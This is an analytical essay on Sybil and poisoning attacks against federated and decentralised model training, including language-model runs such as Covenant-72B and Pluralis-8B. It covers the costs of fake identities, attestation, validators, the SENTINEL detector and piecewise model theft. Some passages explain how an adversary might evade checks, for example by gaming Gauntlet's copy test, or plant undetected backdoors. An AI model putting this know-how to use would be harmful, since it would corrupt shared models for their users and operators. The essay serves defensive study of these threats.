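In the experiments with fake participants, researchers add the fakes themselves, but operators of working systems have to decide whom to admit. They have two main approaches. When training runs on millions of consumer phones, the operator doesn't want to identify the owners, so it checks the devices instead. Training among hospitals or banks rarely involves more than a hundred participants, so an administrator can list them by name.

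### Phones that prove they are genuine

Google's published design for Android phones, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), lets phones take part anonymously, so the server can't check users' identities and relies on remote attestation instead. Generally, the phone reports its hardware and software and signs the report with a key its owner can't extract (or a service run by the platform's maker signs it), and the server checks the signature. An emulated phone should fail this check because it has no such key, and a phone with a modified operating system should fail because its report doesn't match an approved one. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) cites Play Integrity, Google's current service for such checks.

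Attestation raises the price of an identity from nothing to roughly the price of a phone, but it doesn't check the data. If someone feeds false text to an unmodified keyboard app on a genuine phone, the phone still passes attestation. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* claims only that attestation gives some protection against poisoning.

The phones also enforce some of the rules themselves. In the system described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), each phone checks a log of its own past contributions before it takes part, for instance to ensure it contributes no more than once a day. Modified software that got past attestation could ignore the log. An enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove what code it is running, would make this harder, but Eichner and colleagues note that enclaves aren't widely available on phones.

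A fake phone may even get more influence than a real one if it is always available. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained over 38 days. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point (charging and on Wi-Fi), but only 8.5 million contributed. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times. With 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones, the average contributor took part about 2.3 times. Under the limit Google used for an English model, one contribution every six days, a phone that was always available could have taken part up to seven times.

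### Google's newer system

Daly and colleagues also describe the replacement that Google now uses for Gboard. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and training runs in enclaves on Google's servers. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log to confirm which programs may decrypt the data. This protection therefore depends on AMD and Intel, which make the server processors, and on outsiders who inspect the published programs. These checks let phones verify the server, but the paper doesn't describe how the server verifies phones.

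The new design does make some attacks harder. All uploads arrive before training starts, so a fake phone can't watch the model and respond to it in every round, as MPAF and PoisonedFL do. The phone also sends examples instead of an update, and the server's program computes the gradient. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) explains why this limits an attacker, using the function $\max(x, y)$ as an example. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so falsifying data can't produce a value of 1,000, which an attacker could claim by writing the update directly.

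An adversary can still upload invented text from many phones. In the newer version of the Japanese run, the program used all 17.8 million uploads without favoring any. An adversary therefore no longer benefits from always being available, and its influence depends on its share of the uploads.

Google's researchers also use "Sybil attack" for the reverse situation, in which the operator invents participants to spy on a real one. Suppose a phone agrees to contribute only to a sum over 1,000 people. The operator can invent the other 999 and have them all report zero, so the sum equals the real person's value. Secure aggregation doesn't help, because it reveals this sum, and attestation doesn't help if the operator checks it. Eichner and colleagues instead let phones verify that the server's program adds enough random noise to protect each person even if everybody else is fake. This protects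 privacy without requiring distinct identities, but it doesn't stop fake participants from damaging the model.

### Organisations with keys and certificates

Software for training models across organisations usually authenticates participants with cryptographic keys. In NVIDIA FLARE, an administrator lists the participating sites, and a tool gives each one a private key and a certificate from the project's own authority. The server and the site check each other's certificates when they connect. Daly and colleagues cite a project that used FLARE to train fraud detection on data from several banks. In Flower, another open-source framework, the operator can choose to register each participant's public key and have the server turn away anyone who can't prove they hold a registered key.

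| | Phones with attestation | Organisations with keys or certificates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message authentication | Shows that a genuine phone and app sent the message, but not whose | Yes |
| Digital signatures on updates | Not part of the published design | Not from a secure connection alone |
| Distinctness | About one identity per phone, but one person can own many phones | Only if the administrator checks who runs each site |
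| Persistence | Each phone keeps its own record | Yes, while the key or certificate is valid |
| Whom the server trusts | The makers of the phone and its operating system | The administrator |

If members other than the server want evidence of who sent an update, they need something like the signed ledger entries in the hospital system of Tertulino and colleagues.

Intel's OpenFL can also check how an organisation trained. As Daly and colleagues describe it, participants train inside enclaves, and the server confirms which code ran there before it accepts an update. This stops a hospital from sending an arbitrary vector, but the hospital can still run the approved code on false records. Whoever runs the server also has to trust Intel, which makes the enclaves.

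Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks on this kind of training unlikely, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. That is plausible for established banks and hospitals, as long as somebody vetted the members carefully.

### How many participants an attacker could control

Researchers disagree about whether the attacks in the literature are realistic for phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, argue that most are not. Earlier papers typically simulated 50 to 100 participants and gave the adversary 20% to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an adversary with a quarter of them would control 250 million phones.

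They propose much lower limits. An adversary that only falsifies data might control up to 0.1% of phones, which for Gboard is a million. One that breaks into phones to write its own updates might control up to 0.01%, or 100,000 Gboard phones. These limits come from surveys of the field and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

The argument for the limits is mainly about cost. An adversary would have to buy phones for about $25 each and break their protections, rent a large network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The adversary would also have to evade anti-malware software and Android's own checks, and might need engineers to keep up with changes to the target app. Anyone with that much access could probably earn more from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the company behind the app might reach a share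 above 10%, but would probably also control the server.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks within these limits against a plain average. The table gives the model's accuracy. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% falsify data | 0.01% write their own updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
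| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They call the plain average highly robust on this evidence, but accuracy on FEMNIST fell by ten points when one participant in 10,000 was malicious, which is hard to dismiss. Their case is stronger for systems with simple defences, such as a limit on the size of updates. With these defences, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were malicious.

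The limits apply to compromised phones, not fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume production systems already have adequate protection against Sybil attacks. They say an operator with millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation before using federated learning.

Cao and Gong replied in 2022 that fake participants are much cheaper than compromised ones, partly because the attacker doesn't have to evade anti-malware software on a victim's device. Xie and colleagues say someone could attack Google's next-word prediction from a laptop with emulated phones. But attestation is meant to exclude emulated phones, so which side is right depends on how reliably it does so, and neither side measured that.

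Cao and Gong also object that a single compromised phone can do serious damage if the server picks it near the end of training. Shejwalkar and colleagues picked 25 to 50 participants per round in their simulations. If 0.01% of phones are compromised, about one in 200 rounds of 50 phones would include at least one of them. About half of Google's rounds of 6,500 phones would, so the server would almost certainly pick a compromised phone near the end of training. But that phone would be one of 6,500, and a limit on the size of each contribution would leave it little influence.

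### Fakes that use stolen data

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, suggest that each side is right about different systems. They accept that nobody can add many fake identities to Gboard or Apple's Siri, an assumption they apparently take from Shejwalkar and colleagues. They consider other systems more exposed, such as apps built on third-party software and social networks that already have many fake accounts.

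They also study a mixed attack in which the adversary compromises a few real participants, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to plan updates for many fake participants. Their cost estimate assumes that hijacked devices, such as traffic cameras, cost $1 each and that only one in 100 runs the target application. The adversary therefore has to buy 20,000 devices to get 200 genuine participants, whereas any device can serve as a fake participant.

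The table shows attacks on CIFAR-10 with about 20% hostile participants and the median as the defence. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 10%.

| Attack | Compromised | Fake | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake participants only | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| Mixed | 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.7% |
| Compromised participants only | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Data from three participants made the fakes almost as damaging as 200 compromised participants. The cost difference is less informative because it follows from the assumption that one device in 100 runs the app. On Android phones, where Gboard is common, a much larger share of hijacked devices would have the app, so compromised participants would cost much less relative to fakes.

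Some later researchers have adopted the stricter limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. *BadSampler* (2024), for example, criticises earlier attack papers for unrealistic assumptions and keeps its own experiments within those limits.

### What a verified account costs

Measured prices exist for a related product. Many online platforms send a code by text message to confirm that a new user has a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes on behalf of people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge, in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), introduced an index of what vendors charge for this on more than 500 platforms. Researchers drew these national averages from data for July 2024 to July 2025:

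| Country | Average price of one verification |
| --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Prices also differ between platforms, with a worldwide average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.10 for X. The Jerusalem Post quotes one of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, who suggests that accounts on messaging apps may cost more because the apps vet users more strictly. Stricter admission checks therefore seem to raise the price of a fake identity considerably, but only to a few dollars.

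A verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since platforms block many of the cheap virtual ones. If buyers pay for failed attempts, the average American price of $0.26 per verification becomes $1.24 per working account at a 21% success rate, or $0.29 at 90%.

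Suppose an app has 10,000 honest American users and lets anyone with a verified phone number join its training. An adversary could add 10,000 fake users for $2,900 at the higher success rate or $12,400 at the lower one. It would then control half of all identities, enough to defeat the median.

### An estimate for a keyboard model

Google doesn't admit phones by text message, but its published figures allow an estimate for a very large system. Let $h$ be the 17.8 million phones that uploaded data for the Japanese model. To reach a hostile share $\varphi$ of all identities at a price $p$ each, an adversary has to spend

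$$C = \frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\,h\,p$$

The table uses the measured price of a verification in Japan and Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate of $25 for a phone.

| Hostile share | Fake identities | At $4.93 each | At $25 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1,780 | $8,800 | $45,000 |
| 0.1% | 17,800 | $88,000 | $450,000 |
| 1% | 180,000 | $890,000 | $4.5 million |
| 10% | 2.0 million | $9.8 million | $49 million |
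| 50% | 17.8 million | $88 million | $445 million |

These figures partly support both sides of the dispute. Matching the number of honest phones would be enormously expensive, so simulations with a hostile share of 20% or more look unrealistic for Gboard. But Shejwalkar and colleagues think an adversary could control at most 0.1%, and buying that many phones would cost less than half a million dollars, which a determined company or government could afford.

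The price of an account could be far from the price of an admitted participant. Several things make a participant more expensive:

- A verification is a single text message, while a phone has to pass attestation and have suitable data.
- In the older system, the phone also has to stay charged and connected and do its own training in every round it joins.
- Vendors use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms and spread its cost across them. A phone prepared to attack one keyboard model may have no other buyers.
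- Large orders would probably raise the price. In the month before national elections, the price of a WhatsApp verification rose by 15% on average.

Other factors lower the cost of an attack. An adversary that already runs a large network of hijacked phones for fraud would pay little extra to attack a model with them, and one that bought phones could resell them. If an adversary found a way to make one phone pass attestation as many, the price per identity could fall close to zero, and the table would no longer apply. The prices of $25 for a phone and $1 for a hijacked device are researchers' estimates, whereas the Cambridge index tracks real offers.

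### Attacks that nobody reports

In *VALID*, Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues say that attacking a training run takes tremendous resources and that adversaries are absent the vast majority of the time, but they cite no measurements for this. A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence, because an operator may not notice a successful one. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but only 78% to 82% with one. The operator has never seen the undamaged model, so it may conclude that 80% is the best it can get.

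Testing before release catches some damage. Google compared a model from its new system with the current one on groups of 3.5 million phones each, and measured how fast people typed and how often they changed the keyboard's suggestions. Such a test would probably reveal a ruined model, but would be much less likely to reveal one slightly worse than it could have been, or a backdoor that reacts only to a rare phrase.

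Privacy protections also make it harder to investigate fake phones afterwards. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the operator. In Google's new system, the keys to the uploaded data expire (after 30 days in one example), after which even approved programs can't decrypt an upload to check whether it came from a fake phone.

Market prices are incomplete in a similar way. The Cambridge index covers vendors that sell openly, but its researchers say that state-level actors often rely on their own closed infrastructure. The index therefore omits adversaries that build their own phone farms, though they may be the ones most able to afford an attack on a large model.

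## Training runs that anyone may join

Several groups have trained large language models over the internet, on machines that belong to other people. The earlier runs were whitelisted, meaning that organisers approved each participant. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: INTELLECT-1, which trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 14 machines, and Psyche Consilience, which trained one with 40 billion. In both runs, the whitelist served the same purpose as the generals' list of names. An organiser with 14 participants can probably find out whether two of them are the same company.

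In 2026 two groups completed training runs that they call permissionless. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trained Pluralis-8B. The table gives the size of the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants at a time | Who could join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
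| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 | those on the whitelist |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | those on the whitelist |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 counted, on average | anyone, but a validator chose whose updates counted |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | about 60, plus the operator's machines | anyone who passed the operator's admission check |

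### How Covenant-72B chose its contributors

A participant in Covenant-72B registers on Bittensor, a blockchain that coordinates people who supply computing power for AI work, and trains under a numbered identity called a UID. It needs a machine with at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors. In each round, it trains its own copy of the model for about 20 minutes, compresses the changes and uploads them to online storage that the other participants can read. A validator picks at most 20 updates. Every participant then downloads those updates, averages them and applies the result, so all copies of the model stay identical.

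The validator uses a scoring system called Gauntlet, which also determines participants' rewards:

1. It runs quick checks on everyone, for instance whether a participant is still active and has the current model.
2. For some of the participants, it applies the update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small batch of text.
3. It compares the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If the other text improved more, the participant gets a negative score.
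4. It keeps a rating for each participant from round to round, because a score from one small batch is noisy.
5. It combines the rating with the quick checks and selects the round's contributors.

Step 3 is meant to penalize copying. Suppose an operator runs two UIDs but trains only once and submits the same update under both. The second UID is assigned different text, which the operator did not train on. The update should improve that text about as much as any other, so the second UID would get a negative score roughly half the time, and its rating would fall.

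Gauntlet doesn't check who controls a UID. An operator with several UIDs is limited mainly by the work each UID must do, much as in BTARD. Gauntlet's check on that work is weaker because it only measures whether an update helps, while a BTARD validator recomputes the gradient and compares it exactly. An operator might get around step 3 by training one update on the text assigned to both UIDs, since that update should improve the model more on both sets than on unrelated text. It is unclear whether the validator would notice.

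An adversary with enough hardware could control a majority of contributors without tricks. The average round had 16.9 contributors, so nine UIDs would have been a majority. At one machine per UID, they would need 72 processors. That much hardware is expensive for an individual but not for a company or a government.

### What the validator can and can't catch

Lidin and colleagues scale updates relative to their median length before averaging them, so a single hostile participant can't overwhelm the others with a huge update. But if most contributors were hostile, they would also control the median length. The average has no other protection against outliers, so the defence depends mostly on the validator's loss test. Like FLTrust, this test checks each update against text the validator trusts. It could easily miss a backdoor, as could Google's tests before release.

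The rating depends on persistent identities, but UIDs can change owners. If a buyer kept the previous owner's rating, an adversary could get a good rating by buying a UID that already had one.

Lidin and colleagues counted 70 UIDs and call this a lower bound on the number of distinct participants, because some UIDs may have changed owners. But one participant may also have owned several UIDs, so the true number could be lower than 70.

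On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs counted, so the validator left out about 30% of submissions. Lidin and colleagues say that it filters out updates that look low-quality or dishonest, such as suspected copies. They also kept more participants active than the run needed, so that replacements were ready when someone dropped out. They don't say how many submissions were left out for each reason, so the 30% can't be read as a rate of attacks.

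The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, an older model that Meta trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%, and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Any bad updates that got past the validator didn't ruin the model. But in the simulated attacks, researchers knew how many participants were hostile and what they were trying to do. Nobody knows this about Covenant-72B, which may have had no serious attacker.

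Open registration removed the whitelist but gave the validator much the same power to decide whose updates entered the model. Lidin and colleagues describe a single validator and don't name its operator. An adversary who took over the validator could fill all 20 places with their own UIDs.

### Agora's admission authority

Avraham and colleagues work at Pluralis Research, a company that trains models on consumer hardware. A single consumer graphics card can't hold a large model, so Agora splits the model into stages of consecutive layers. Pluralis-8B had seven stages. Text enters the first stage, each stage passes its results to the next, and the last one calculates the error. Signals then travel back through the stages so each can adjust its parameters. Several machines hold copies of the same stage and work on different text. Programs called trainers carry the signals from one stage to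 the next.

The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and used 330 machines from outside contributors, who joined and left throughout. Before any of them could take part, a central service called the Authorizer checked that the machine:

- was fast enough and had enough memory,
- ran an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software,
- could be reached by the other machines, and
- belonged to an account that Pluralis could ban.

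The Authorizer then assigned the machine to a stage and signed a credential for its public key. When two machines connect, each checks the other's credential and verifies that the other holds the matching private key, without needing to contact the Authorizer. Credentials expire quickly, so Pluralis can remove a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

This is similar to the identity check for hospitals that Tertulino and colleagues tested, except that the Authorizer examines machines instead of organisations. It provides message authentication and some persistence. It provides little distinctness, because one account can have several machines, and Avraham and colleagues don't mention any check that each person has only one account.

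The admission figures show how hard it is to count people. The service received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 330 machines from 208 of those addresses, so some contributors probably ran more than one machine. Many machines later left at the same moment. Avraham and colleagues suggest that an operator may have withdrawn, or that a computing provider or network may have failed. If one operator withdrew, that operator had held a large part of the run under many identities.

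Pluralis admitted only about 60 outside machines at a time, and 89% of the rejected requests arrived when the run was full. The limit prevents an adversary from outnumbering everyone with a thousand machines, but each place the adversary takes is unavailable to an honest contributor. After the run filled up, about 17 machines a day left it. If an adversary's machines never left and took half of the openings, they would hold half of the 60 places after about five days.

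### How much of the run Pluralis kept for itself

Outside contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and kept four of its own machines in each middle stage, alongside about 12 from contributors, so each stage would still have had a working copy even if every contributor had left.

Pluralis's machines also calculated the averages that kept copies of a stage similar. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged 5% of their parameters, a different 5% each time. Avraham and colleagues reserved this job for their own machines because an unreliable contributor could disrupt a round by leaving halfway through.

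This protects against a contributor who miscalculates the average, but not against one who sends false parameters to be averaged. The published procedure drops machines that respond too slowly but doesn't limit the values they send, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that one participant can move a weighted average to any value. The average also weights each machine by the number of examples it has processed. Each machine keeps that count itself, so one with altered software could inflate its weight.

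A lot therefore depends on the software check. It did reject some modified copies, but these were only part of a group that made up less than 0.5% of all rejections. Contributors also own the machines and can change them after admission. The attestation that Google uses for phones relies on a key that the owner can't extract, and Avraham and colleagues don't describe anything similar for the Authorizer. Once a machine has joined, Pluralis can only watch what it reports and, as they acknowledge, has no direct way to confirm that it is doing its work.

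To test fault tolerance, Avraham and colleagues switched off up to five contributors' machines while the machines were sending parameters. The remaining machines completed more than 90% of the exchange. A machine that goes silent is much easier to deal with than one that sends plausible false values, as the Byzantine generals problem also shows.

Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B, which ran for 60,000 steps, with a similar run on a dedicated cluster, which they stopped after 27,000. Over those 27,000 steps, Pluralis-8B's training loss was slightly higher. Its loss jumped when the large group of machines left, and recovered within a few thousand steps. As with Covenant-72B, this is good evidence that training can cope with ordinary failures and constant turnover, but it provides little evidence about whether training can withstand deliberate attacks.

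### Why a median can't check a pipeline

In most of the systems described so far, every participant sends an update for the same set of parameters, so a server can take the median of the updates. This doesn't work for the signals that pass between stages. If ten machines hold the third stage, each processes different text and sends its output to the fourth stage separately, so the median of the ten outputs wouldn't represent any of the text.

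False signals also spread. If a machine in the second stage sends random numbers, an honest machine in the third stage will process them correctly and still pass on nonsense. A check after the third stage would accuse the wrong machine. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that some errors become visible only after several stages.

Machines within a stage do hold the same parameters, so a robust rule can be applied to their averages. Dolatabadi and colleagues, also at Pluralis, tested their method with Krum and another robust rule for these averages, and found that adding the rules had no significant effect on training.

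### How SENTINEL checks the signals

SENTINEL places trusted verifiers between the stages, and every signal passes through one of them. Recomputing each machine's work would take up half of the computing power. A verifier instead keeps a running average of the signals from each stage. If $\bar h_t$ is the average output of a stage's machines at step $t$, the running average is

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

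With $\beta = 0.9$, the newest step counts for a tenth of the total. The verifier measures how far each machine's signal is from the running average in four ways, such as the average difference between the numbers and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It flags a machine when any of these distances is unusual compared with recent ones. Suppose a quarter of recent distances were below 0.9, half below 1.0 and three quarters below 1.1. With the usual multiplier of 1.5, the verifier would flag distances that differ from 1.0 by more than 1.5 times the gap between 0.9 and 1.1, so those below 0.7 or above 1.3. It adjusts the multiplier during training to keep false alarms rare.

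When a verifier flags a machine, it alerts the verifiers further along to ignore the odd signals that result from the bad one. Five violations lead to a ban, as does a single extreme one. A machine that behaves well for 100 steps has one violation removed.

In the main experiments, 128 machines trained a language model with 600 million parameters. A quarter of the machines in each stage were hostile, and only a quarter of the hostile machines attacked at the same time. The loss was 3.82 without an attack. The F1 score in the table combines the share of attackers that SENTINEL caught with the share of bans that were correct.

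| What attackers sent | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros, in the forward direction | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Signals 100 steps old, in the forward direction | 7.68 | 3.84 | 94% |
| Random numbers, in the backward direction | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Subtle noise, in the backward direction | 4.18 | 3.94 | 88% |
| Reversed signals, in the backward direction | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
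| Signals with 1% of the signs flipped, in the backward direction | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

Sending zeros destroyed the undefended model, whose loss of 11.76 is what a model gets by guessing evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. SENTINEL stopped the most damaging attacks but missed some weaker ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that attackers who stay below a fixed threshold can shift the final model by at most an amount proportional to that threshold. The missed attacks still did harm, since a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 means that the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average.

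Dolatabadi and colleagues claim that SENTINEL's F1 scores are consistently above 90%, but several of their results are lower. When 37.5% of the machines were hostile and used a mixture of attacks, the scores were between 87% and 90%. In one of these tests, about one in six banned machines was honest. With a larger model of 4 billion parameters, the score was 80% and nearly a third of the attackers escaped detection, although the model's loss was only 0.05 above normal. In a test with old signals and a model of 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL caught every attacker, but more than 60% of the machines it banned were honest.

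### SENTINEL against a single adversary with many identities

SENTINEL works only if fewer than half of the machines in each stage are hostile, because a hostile majority could gradually pull the running average towards its own signals. It also needs an initial period with only honest machines, to learn what normal signals look like. Pluralis-8B had such a period, since Pluralis admitted no outsiders for the first 5,000 steps. The verifiers and the machines in the first and last stages must also be honest.

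A Sybil attack makes the first of these conditions hard to guarantee. Even if hostile machines are a minority overall, too many may land in the same stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if the system assigns machines to stages at random, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ as long as the number of hostile machines is at most

$$\frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

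where $p$ is the number of stages and $d$ is the number of machines in each. With five stages of 100 machines and $\epsilon = 1\%$, this allows 161 hostile machines out of 500. With five stages of 16, it allows four out of 80. For the layout in the main experiments, with 16 stages of eight machines, the formula gives a negative number for any $\epsilon$ below 29%, so it guarantees nothing useful. The experiments avoided the problem by giving every stage the same share of hostile machines.

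The formula is cautious, and a direct calculation gives a more accurate probability for a layout like that of Pluralis-8B. Each middle stage has four machines run by Pluralis and 12 run by contributors, so an adversary needs eight to make up half of a stage. If the adversary holds 20 of the 60 contributor places and machines are assigned at random, it has about a 5% chance of getting eight in some stage. With 30 places, the chance is about 70%. However, the Authorizer sends each new machine to the stage that most needs help rather than to a random one, so an adversary may be able to influence where its machines go by choosing when to join.

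Another problem is that SENTINEL's basic design assumes attackers don't collude. In tests, it kept working when up to 60% of the hostile machines attacked together, but above that it wrongly flagged many more honest ones. An adversary who runs all the hostile machines can easily make them all attack together.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested attackers who know how SENTINEL works and try to drag the running average slowly towards a target. SENTINEL caught all of them when a quarter of each stage was hostile. This result is encouraging, but the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks.

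SENTINEL also doesn't stop a banned operator from returning with a new account. It leaves this to whatever admits machines, which in Agora would be the Authorizer.

### Collecting the pieces of a model

An adversary may also use Sybils to steal the model instead of damaging it. Pluralis wants contributors to earn money from the models they help train, which works only if nobody can leave with a full copy. Splitting a model into stages helps, because each machine holds only one piece. But a participant can save its piece, leave, and return under a new name in the hope of getting a different piece. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) calls this a piecewise Sybil attack.

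In Pluralis-8B, 106 of the 208 admitted addresses came back at least once. If each admission led to a random one of the five middle stages, a participant would see all five after about 11 admissions on average, and sooner with several machines. The participant still wouldn't have the first and last stages, which Pluralis kept. Pluralis had machines in every stage and regularly saved copies of the stages, so it could have assembled the whole model, even though Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever holds the full weights.

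Long and colleagues' defence changes the model's stages over time so that old ones don't work with new ones. In a very simple model, the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 0.5, so together they multiply by 3. The system picks a random number, say 4, then multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages are now 24 and 0.125, which together still multiply by 3. Later it picks 5, and they become 120 and 0.025. An adversary who saved the first stage at 24 and the second at 0.025 has a model that multiplies by 0.6 instead of 3. For real models, the defence uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, so the adversary can't find the correction by trying a few values.

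The usual language model design links each stage to both its neighbours in a way that makes the pieces harder to match. The adversary then has to collect all of them within three consecutive changes. Newcomers must also wait two changes before they get a piece, so an adversary can't quickly move from one stage to another.

Suppose the adversary controls a share $p$ of all machines, and a model has $S$ stages with $R$ copies of each. If the system assigns machines at random at every step, the chance of collecting all the pieces within $T$ steps is

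$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S \quad\text{without the defence, and}\quad 1-\left(1-\left[1-(1-p)^{3R}\right]^S\right)^{T-2} \quad\text{with it.}$$

The table applies these formulas to ten stages with ten copies each over 1,000 steps.

| Adversary's share of machines | Without the defence | With the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99.95% | about 1 in 2 trillion |
| 1% | practically certain | 0.14% |
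| 5% | practically certain | practically certain |

In practice the adversary's chances should be lower, because the system would let machines keep their stage instead of reassigning them at every step. But the table shows how much the defence depends on the adversary's share. Extra identities alone don't raise that share, since each participant has to prove that it has a machine able to run a stage. The identity assumption therefore becomes an assumption about hardware, namely that no adversary can supply more than a small fraction of the machines a large model needs. Long and colleagues take this for granted, along with the honesty of most participants, but acknowledge that security weakens if many are dishonest.

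The defence also relies on participants to delete each random matrix after using it. A participant that stayed in one stage and kept all the matrices could work out how to match old and new pieces at that stage's borders. An adversary with a few permanent identities in the right stages could therefore make the pieces its other identities collected much more useful. The formulas don't account for this.

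An adversary with a complete set of mismatched pieces could also try to repair them by further training. In tests with a model of about one billion parameters, this took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch. Theft is therefore hardly worthwhile, at least with the repair methods Long and colleagues tried. The changes added only 1.6% to training time. All the tests simulated the participants on one machine. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, a common training algorithm that the published version of the defence doesn't support.

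If nobody can assemble the model's weights, nobody can examine them. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some safety evaluations and makes a harmful model harder to shut down. It would also make it harder to search the model for a backdoor that a hostile participant planted during training.
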